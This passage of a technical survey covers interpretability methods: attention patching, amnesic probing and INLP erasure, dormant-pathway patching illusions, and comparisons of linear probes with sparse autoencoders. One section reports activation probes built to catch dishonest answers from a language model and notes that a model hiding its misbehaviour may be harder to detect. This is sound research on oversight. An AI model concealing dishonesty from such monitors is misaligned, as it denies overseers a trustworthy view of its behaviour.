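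The probes' data may have contributed to this. It contained only ten bases, so there were at most 58 combinations of B and D, and the random folds placed the same combinations in both training and test sets. A probe with 384 weights could partly rely on a stored table of powers.

Darade and Thorat tested what the model uses by blocking attention from the two output positions to the token for D. Blocking it at every layer reduced accuracy to 32%, and blocking it from the second layer on reduced accuracy to 35%. Blocking it from the third layer on left accuracy at 91%, and blocking it from the fifth layer on had almost no effect. The model therefore depends most on information it takes from D's token in very early layers. The experiment doesn't identify that information, because the quotients were already decodable there.

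They settled this by patching. They ran a second problem, the donor, and at all ten layers replaced everything the output positions read from D's token with what those positions would have read from it in the donor. (In attention, these are the token's keys, which determine how much attention it receives, and its values, which are the information copied.) Each donor differed from the original problem in one input and had a different answer. The donors in the second column are made-up examples for N = 300, B = 16, D = 1.

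| Donor differs in | Example | Rounded quotient in the donor | Kept its own answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N = 100 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| B | B = 10 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| D | D = 0 | 300 | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions took the rounded quotient from D's token, the donor with N = 100 would change the answer from 2 to 6, and the donor with B = 10 would change it to 14 (30 mod 16). If they took B^D from this token, a donor with a different base would also change the answer. No answer changed in either condition, so the output positions read D from this token and none of the intermediate values. The patch replaced everything the route carries, so this result doesn't depend on finding the right direction for any intermediate value.

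Darade and Thorat claim only that this route, from D's token to the output, doesn't carry the intermediate values. A search for other routes found that about a fifth of the attention connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy, and that N, B and D reached the output positions mostly separately. The output positions could still compute the quotient from these three inputs, but the study doesn't examine how those positions combine the inputs.

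### Erasing a property from BERT

The usual method of removal goes back to Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They reasoned that if a model uses a property, its predictions should get worse when the property is no longer available. To remove properties, they used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) had introduced for removing protected attributes from text representations:

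1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses from every state. For a single direction u of length 1, this is h′ = h − (u·h)u.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed states and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of that baseline.

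One round of projection is rarely enough because several directions can each carry part of the information. The researcher multiplies all the projections into a single matrix and applies it to the state while the model runs.

Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Without any erasure, it was right 94% of the time.

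| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
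| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column shows the control, in which random directions were removed. Removing many directions harms the model whatever they contain, so only the loss beyond the control's is evidence that the model uses the property. That difference is large for both kinds of part-of-speech tag. It is small for dependencies, because both removals took out 738 of 768 dimensions and left the model with little information. The comparison therefore gives little support to Elazar and colleagues' claim that BERT needs dependency information.

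Probes detected phrase boundaries well above the baseline, yet erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell by one or two points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the drop in prediction accuracy after erasure (p = 0.871), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

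INLP may also remove more than necessary. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with mean projection, which removes the directions along which the class averages differ, and LEACE, which makes the property linearly unreadable while changing the states as little as possible. In two of three cases, random projections hurt the model more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that the model used the property. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE.

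### Deleting a direction may not delete the value

Many studies delete only the direction that one probe found, without repeating the process. Jiang tested whether this removes the value by training a new probe on the changed states. In a small transformer that tracked bracket depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In a small Mamba model that tracked parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

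Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Suppose the state contains a value y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that coordinate gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y exactly from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers read the first coordinate and doesn't change if they read the second. The value is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

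If deleting a probe's direction causes a large drop in performance and deleting random directions does no damage, later layers must depend on the probe's direction. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a probe's direction for the truth of a statement changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. This supports the claim that the model uses that direction, but not that it needs every form in which the information is present.

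When removing a value does not hurt the model's performance, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may still use that value. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that removing bracket depth from the residual stream did not hurt performance, and concluded that the model encodes depth without using it. That conclusion holds only if depth could no longer be decoded afterwards. In the same study, removing the directions for distance did not hurt performance either, but interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the model used those directions to decide which tokens to attend to.

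In the two-coordinate example, the state is (y, y), so its average is (0, 0) when y is 0 and (1, 1) when y is 1. The class averages therefore differ along (1, 1). Removing that direction from the state leaves (0, 0), which erases both copies of y. This is why mean projection can succeed in one step where removing the direction of a probe's weights fails.

### Erasure against random subspaces

Jiang then repeated the removals with INLP, deleting up to 256 of the 768 directions in two pretrained models fine-tuned on the tracking tasks. The loss is relative,

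loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance),

so 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing. For a model that was always right about parity, a loss of 0.71 would mean an accuracy of 64.5%. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Model and task | Probe before | New probe after erasure | Loss from erasure | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
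| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, bracket depth | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

For parity, erasure did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions, although deleting a single direction had lowered performance by only 0.02% in Mamba and at most 3.6% in Pythia. The results for bracket depth are less clear because erasure removed a full third of the state, and removing random directions did considerable damage in Pythia. The size of the parity losses is also uncertain, because Pythia's losses had a standard deviation of 0.35 across runs and erasure was incomplete in most cases.

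In smaller models trained from scratch, erasure caused losses of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of architecture and task (parity and permutations), while erasing random directions caused losses of at most 0.039. Jiang contrasts this with losses of 0 to 4.9% from erasing single directions. But an appendix lists single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity models, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

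These losses show that erasure works where deleting one direction doesn't. They are weaker evidence that the model uses intermediate values, because in Jiang's tasks the running state at each position is also the answer the model has to give there. Parity only became readable in the last three blocks of Pythia and the last two of Mamba, and removing an answer just before the model outputs it should hurt performance. Erasing a carry, or b in the two-step problem, would be a more informative test because the model doesn't have to output either value.

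In one small Mamba model, erasing 23 directions at the last layer reduced a new probe to chance but did not reduce the model's performance. Only normalisation and a linear output layer follow that layer. The output layer was therefore still able to read parity where the fitted probes could not, perhaps with help from the normalisation, the only non-linear step left. A claim that no linear probe can read a value therefore covers only the probes that the researcher managed to fit.

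### The most readable layer and the most sensitive one

Jiang deleted the probe's direction at every block of the pretrained models and found that, for bracket depth, the damage was not greatest where the probe read the value best.

| Model | Most readable block | Loss there | Most sensitive block | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 18.6% | 8 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 3.8% | 10 | 21.2% |
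| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 0.7% | 20 | 46.3% |

Jiang's claim that the most readable and most sensitive layers differ in every pretrained model holds only for bracket depth. For parity and permutations, readability and sensitivity both peak in the last block of Pythia-160M, and Mamba has no clearly sensitive block. Pythia-160M's most readable block is also poorly defined, because probes were near their maximum accuracy from the seventh block on. Mamba gives stronger evidence of a difference on bracket depth, because sensitivity fell from 46.3% to 0.7% over four blocks while the probe's accuracy stayed high.

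The table comes from deleting single directions, so it shows where the model is sensitive to the form of the value that the probe found, not where it needs the value. In Mamba, no single direction at the second-to-last block seemed to matter for parity, but patching the whole state there recovered 97.5% of the difference in the output score. A researcher choosing a layer for an intervention should therefore test several instead of taking the one with the best probe.

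### Moving a carry

Replacing a value along a direction is more specific than deleting it, because it predicts a particular new answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tried this with the carry into a column. Let u be the probe's direction with length 1, and μ₀ and μ₁ the average positions along it without and with a carry. For a problem with carry c, the intervention moves the state to the other average:

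h′ = h + (μ₁₋c − u·h)u.

If the model reads the carry from this direction, it should now favour the answer that the opposite carry would give. It favoured that answer no more than when the researchers moved the state the same distance along three random directions perpendicular to u. The paper rightly cautions that this result doesn't show that carry information is absent or irrelevant. The probes beat the majority baseline by at most 20 points on average, so their directions may represent the carry poorly. The model could also have read the original carry from other directions or positions.

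### Effects through a dormant pathway

The opposite error is a patch that works for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, construct it in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called *dormant*. The third carries the input to the output.

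When x = 1, we can patch in the state from x = 5 along only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as if the patch had replaced the value, but the third unit, which carries the value to the output, hasn't changed. The output changed because the difference in the first unit caused the patch to raise the second unit from 0 to 2.

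Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and John then gives something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". An earlier analysis had found that attention heads pass on which name came first, and that the MLPs contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the names had been in the other order. The middle column below gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the preference is gone.

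| What the patch replaces | Preference lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the MLP's activations along one direction has a large effect, even though replacing all of them has none. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions don't influence its output, so a trained direction can easily combine one of them with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but normally barely varies. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem. They recommend removing the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checking whether the rest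 still has the effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they see these as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also show that the third unit of the small network fails the test, even though everyone agrees it is the right one. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

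This objection depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, removes the discrepancy and makes the output 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the discrepancy larger. The same is true of the misleading direction, because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, and the rescaled patch replaces exactly that combination. Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail it without, so the small network can't show whether the test is reliable.

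Their objections to Makelov and colleagues' experiments are stronger. The first experiment changed 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task more than 90% of the time, which is close to no effect. The second, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not work for any other. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the first result by arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three components that each halve the model's preference would together change its answer. That is reasonable, but it means the MLP result is an effect on the model's preferences, with hardly any effect on its answers.

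A study of intermediate values aims to learn what the network does on ordinary problems, and a patch that activates a dormant direction doesn't show that. Patching the whole state is a simple comparison because it can't combine parts of two states within one position. If a trained direction works much better than the whole state, the researcher has to explain why. Better performance alone doesn't prove the direction wrong, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful also outperforms the whole state.

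The size of the change can't be used to detect the problem either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the part of a difference along one direction is never longer than the whole difference, so the patched state can look normal in scale. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes restricting each patched state to weighted averages of real states from the intended class. Researchers still dispute how often dormant pathways matter in practice, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that detectors for harmful cases need to be tested on examples whose correct classification is known.

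### An order for the tests

The first step after deleting a value should be to check whether a new probe can still recover it, since this takes only one probe fit. If the new probe can, the model's accuracy after the deletion doesn't show whether the model needs the value.

The next step is to erase the value, confirm with a new probe that it can no longer be read linearly, and compare the effect on the model's performance with that of removing the same number of random directions. If removing random directions does a lot of damage, the researcher should repeat the comparison with fewer directions. If the erasure harms performance no more than the random removal does, this suggests that the model doesn't need the linearly readable value at that position. It may still get the value elsewhere, as Liang and Pan's model did when several vectors held the same intermediate result.

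Patching with donors that differ in one input takes more planning, but it can show which value the model takes from a position. In the problem "a = 150 − b, b = 27 + 16", b is 43 and the answer is 107. Suppose the researcher replaces everything that later positions read from the last token of b's equation. The table shows the expected answer for three donors, depending on what the model takes from that token.

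| The model takes | Donor 160 − b, 27 + 16 | Donor 150 − b, 30 + 16 | Donor 150 − b, 26 + 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second operand only | 107 | 107 | 106 |
| The finished answer | 117 | 104 | 107 |
| The sum b | 107 | 104 | 107 |
| Both operands | 107 | 104 | 107 |

Using the three donors together, a researcher can distinguish among a single copied operand, a finished answer, and the sum. The researcher can't use any donor to distinguish the sum from copies of both operands, because the two always lead to the same answer. To tell those apart, the researcher also has to separate the sum from the copies inside the state, as Merin tries to do with a clamp.

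## Linear probes against sparse autoencoders on labelled classification tasks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labels, but a researcher who has labels can use a trained SAE for probing by fitting a classifier to its latents instead of the raw activations. If the latents match concepts that the model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should need fewer labelled examples than an ordinary linear probe and work better on unfamiliar text. In the broadest comparison so far, ordinary probes usually did as well or better.

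### From latents to a probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe a procedure that later studies have adopted. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether b = 5, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the training prompts and store the residual stream at each prompt's last token, at one layer.
2. Encode each stored vector with the SAE. Let z(j, i) be the strength of latent i on prompt j.
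3. Calculate how much each latent's average strength differs between the positive and the negative prompts, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the strengths of those k latents.

If T₁ contains the n₁ positive prompts and T₀ the n₀ negative ones, the difference for latent i is

D(i) = | (1/n₁) Σ z(j, i) over j in T₁ − (1/n₀) Σ z(j, i) over j in T₀ |,

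and the probe's predicted probability for prompt j is

p(j) = σ(c + Σ w(i) · z(j, i)), summed over the k latents kept,

where σ converts a score into a probability. The regression has an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss and sets many of them to exactly zero. Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for better performance.

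They expected the small number of weights to help when data is scarce or noisy. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B, one of their two models, has 3,584 dimensions, so by Cover's result a linear probe on it can fit any two-class labels on up to 3,585 examples, including wrong labels. A probe on 16 fixed latents has only 17 weights. If a few latents capture the concept, such a probe is much less able to fit noise.

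However, the SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so its latents may lack information that a linear probe could use. The labels also determine which latents the probe gets, and with little data this choice can fit noise. For example, an SAE might have 16,384 latents, of which about 400 are active at a typical token. If each latent were active independently on 2.5% of prompts, then with two positive and two negative training prompts, about ten latents would be active on both positives and neither negative by chance. These could fill most of the probe's 16 places.

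### 113 datasets and a rule for choosing the method

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a message is spam. Only one dataset comes from a collection of arithmetic problems, so the results are better evidence about properties of text than about values that a model computes.

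They used existing SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the raw activations they trained five kinds of baseline:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression after principal component analysis
- nearest neighbours, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron.

Each method could choose among ten settings, and the score was AUROC.

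As with choosing a layer, picking the SAE with the best test score would overstate its usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore let validation data choose the method for each dataset, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines and the SAE probes together. The benefit of having SAE probes available is then

gain = test AUROC of the method chosen from both − test AUROC of the method chosen from the baselines.

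The gain can be negative because an SAE probe may score best on the validation data by chance and then do worse on the test data. Under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, and the average test score fell slightly.

Adding several SAE probes at once makes a lucky result more likely, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, so the rule may disadvantage SAEs somewhat. But the best SAE probe also scored lower on average than logistic regression in a direct comparison. They had also chosen the SAEs and the values of k partly based on test scores across all datasets, which should have slightly favoured the SAE probes.

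### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and unfamiliar data

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to lose slightly when data was plentiful, so their main interest was in four harder situations.

| Difficulty | What they varied | How they compared the methods | Average result on Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Validation rule, with and without SAE probes | No gain from SAE probes |
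| Unbalanced classes | 19 shares of positives, from 5% to 95% | Validation rule, with and without SAE probes | No gain from SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0 to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe no better |
| Unfamiliar test data | 8 datasets with translated or otherwise altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Logistic regression better |

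They dropped the validation rule in the last two rows because performance on validation data with wrong labels or familiar prompts poorly predicts test performance.

With very few training examples, several methods had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE. The rule therefore often selected SAE probes, but this doesn't mean that they were better.

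The results on unfamiliar data are the most surprising, because a latent that represents a concept should respond to it in any wording. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with French translations as the unfamiliar data. A single latent that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUROC of 0.999 on English and 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

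They also checked whether the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents. For each of three tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and the researchers dropped the low-ranking ones. This raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two tasks, recovering only a small part of the lost performance, and didn't work for the third. For the living-room task, the lowest-ranked latent, whose description was about scientific equipment, scored slightly higher on French text than the living-room latent did.

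The average results on Llama-3.1-8B were the same under standard conditions and for the first three difficulties, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few individual tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't repeat the test with unfamiliar data on this model.

### Training with one to ten positive examples

The most unbalanced training sets in that study still had 5% positives. A company that monitors a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of normal examples and only three bad ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this case on two tasks, detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. It compared training on a few positives and all the negatives (1,750 emails or 340 answers) with training on equal numbers of each.

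The table shows what the extra negatives added, averaged over the five best probes. Recall is the share of positives that a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
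| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were very scarce, but the benefit mostly disappeared when the test switched from emails to text messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Increasing them tenfold or twentyfold usually made the probes worse, except for SAE probes, which kept improving.

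The tests included SAE probes with k = 1,024, but the averages combine different kinds of probe, so they can't be used to rank SAE probes against linear ones. The selection formula may cause a problem for SAE probes here. With a single positive example, the average over T₁ is just that example's latents, which reflect its topic and style as well as the property of interest. Adding negatives makes it possible to identify the latents that are common everywhere, but not to tell which of the unusual ones relate to the property.

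The evidence does not fully support the title's claim of reliability. As Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, spam is an easy concept for current models. Misbehaviour that a model tries to hide could be much harder to detect.

### When the baseline can pool too

The best-known positive result is in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024). According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the SAE probes in that paper slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. The SAE probes used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of reading only the last token. The baseline probes also used max-pooling, applied to each dimension of the activations.

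That treatment weakens the baseline, even though it looks fair. A latent's maximum activation shows whether its concept occurred anywhere in the prompt. The maximum of a single residual stream dimension usually has no such meaning, because the model can store a concept along any direction. Suppose a concept's strength is h₁ − h₂, and a prompt has two tokens with the values (2, 0) and (5, 5). The concept has strength 2 at the first token, but taking the maximum of each dimension gives (5, 5), where its strength is 0.

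Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that learns where to look. Its score is

Σ α(t) · (v·h(t)), summed over all tokens t,

where h(t) is the activation at token t and the weights α(t) are the softmax of q·h(t) over the tokens. Training chooses both vectors, q to decide which tokens count and v to read the label from them.

| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | Share of datasets where the SAE probe wins |
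|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or all tokens through learned weights, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain from pooling came from comparing an SAE probe that used the whole prompt with a baseline that used one token. Kantamneni and colleagues report a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If so, the remaining advantage of pooled SAE probes comes from only a few datasets.

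*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that SAE classifiers beat ordinary probes, on safety-related datasets. Its SAE classifiers used all latents, pooled over tokens and then converted to 0 or 1 with a threshold, while its baselines read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they added this conversion to their own pooled probes.

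In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because studies on both sides tried it. The studies also differ in their models, datasets, choice of latents and classifiers. Only an experiment that varies one of these at a time could find the cause. Without such an experiment, beating a baseline that uses only one token doesn't show that latents are a better input than activations.

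### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported another negative result in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they used another 3,850 prompts from other sources. These included harmless requests that looked harmful, and harmful requests disguised in different ways from those in the training set.

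They expected linear probes to perform better on data like the training set, because the probes had been fitted to it, and SAE probes to perform better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to rely on accidental features of the training set.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training set. SAE probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

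Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The table shows how much AUROC these probes lost compared with probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so their losses can't come from having too few latents. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but mattered much more for unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tests an SAE only on familiar data could easily miss this.

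Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations for the weak SAE probes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form. The SAE may also have latents for both accidental and relevant features, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe select the relevant ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The linear probe was also nearly perfect, so SAE probes could hardly have beaten it, and a harder task would have been a better test of their possible advantages.

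The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being. They said the probing result alone would not have been enough for this decision, and also cited other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering them. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour.

### Other layers and newer SAEs

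Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for all tasks because the baselines did best there, which may disadvantage SAE probes. Suppose the model represents some concept with two latents at layer 12 and spreads it over hundreds by layer 20. A probe restricted to 16 latents would lose most of the concept at layer 20, while a linear probe could add up many weak signals. Choosing the layer separately for each method on validation data would remove this disadvantage, but it would also give the linear probes more layers to choose from, so the average result might not change.

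Better SAEs might also close the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

A more recent design had similar results. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) train an SAE together with a linear transformation of the activations. Their SAEs beat the existing ones they tested on 36 tasks from another benchmark, SAEBench, but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. At layer 20, an older design with the same number of active latents outperformed them on those datasets.

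Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues, but their experiments don't support this. They train their baseline probes on only a few selected dimensions of the raw activations. A concept can lie along any direction, so these probes are a weak baseline, as is max-pooling each dimension. Only a comparison with a linear probe trained on all dimensions could answer the original objection.

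### Finding properties that nobody labelled

Labelled classification may be the wrong use for an SAE. Training an SAE needs no labels, so its advantage should be greater when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for this distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025).

In Smith and colleagues' data, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format, and doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The cleaning makes their comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the linear probes learned from data that the SAE had helped to correct.

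Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with an SAE, then tried to repeat them without one. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the best SAE latent responded mainly to punctuation, as the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The researchers later applied the logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

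The other example is CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA lists as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent matched the majority vote most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression. However, all three were about equally accurate on the full test set, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. Logistic regression could also be used to find the wrong labels, since many of the sentences it confidently classified as ungrammatical, despite their being labelled grammatical, were in fact ungrammatical.

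SAEs are still useful despite these results. A linear probe gives one direction, which mixes everything that helps to predict the label, whereas an SAE can show several separate properties, including the second or third most important. Public collections also have descriptions of many latents, but these need checking. For example, a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Readable latents are also weak evidence about what a model has learned, because SAEs trained on models with random weights produce them too.

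When the target is known, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend first trying a well-tuned supervised probe, trained with the same number of labels as any SAE it is compared with. They see a stronger case for an SAE when one set of latents can be used for many questions or can reveal concepts that nobody had specified. The program that generates the problems already supplies labels for an intermediate value such as b, so a linear probe is the natural place to start. An SAE would be more useful for finding out whether the network computes a quantity that the researcher hadn't thought to label.

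## Sparse autoencoders tested where the values are known, and the baselines to run first

For ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which properties a language model represents, so if an SAE has no latent for some property, the SAE may have missed it or the model may never have represented it. Board games and artificial activations make it easier to tell which. A program can compute the board after every move, just as it can compute b for every arithmetic problem. Researchers who generate artificial activations know every direction in them.

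### One latent or many latents per piece

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 SAEs on each of two board-game models: Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT, and a model with the same architecture trained on 16 million human chess games. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers, using only the token just before white's move, so "mine" always meant white.

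The labels are yes-or-no properties of the board, such as whether a white knight is on f3. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 properties in chess, and two colours give 128 in Othello. Both of the study's measures use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

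*Coverage* measures whether single latents match single properties. A latent counts as on when its strength exceeds a fraction t of its maximum, where t ranges from 0 to 0.9. For each property g in the list G, the measure takes the best F1 that any latent i reaches at any threshold, then averages:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(i, t; g), with the maximum over i and t and the sum over all g.

In *board reconstruction*, several latents can represent the same property. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property. On 1,000 other games, they predicted the property whenever at least one of those latents was on. They then computed F1 for each whole board and averaged over the boards. The table gives the best result for each method.

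| | SAE, untrained network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The linear probes were trained on labels, so it is unsurprising that they scored higher than the SAEs. But their scores also show that nearly the whole board was linearly readable, so the SAEs' lower scores reflect a failure of the SAEs rather than the models.

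The coverage scores can be compared with the score of a latent that is on at every position. Its recall would be 1 and its precision would equal the property's frequency p, so its F1 would be 2p/(1 + p). In Othello, each colour occupies about a quarter of the squares on average, which gives a baseline of roughly 0.4. The best SAE's 0.52 is not far above this. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties are true at once, so the baseline is at most 0.08, and 0.48 is a much better result.

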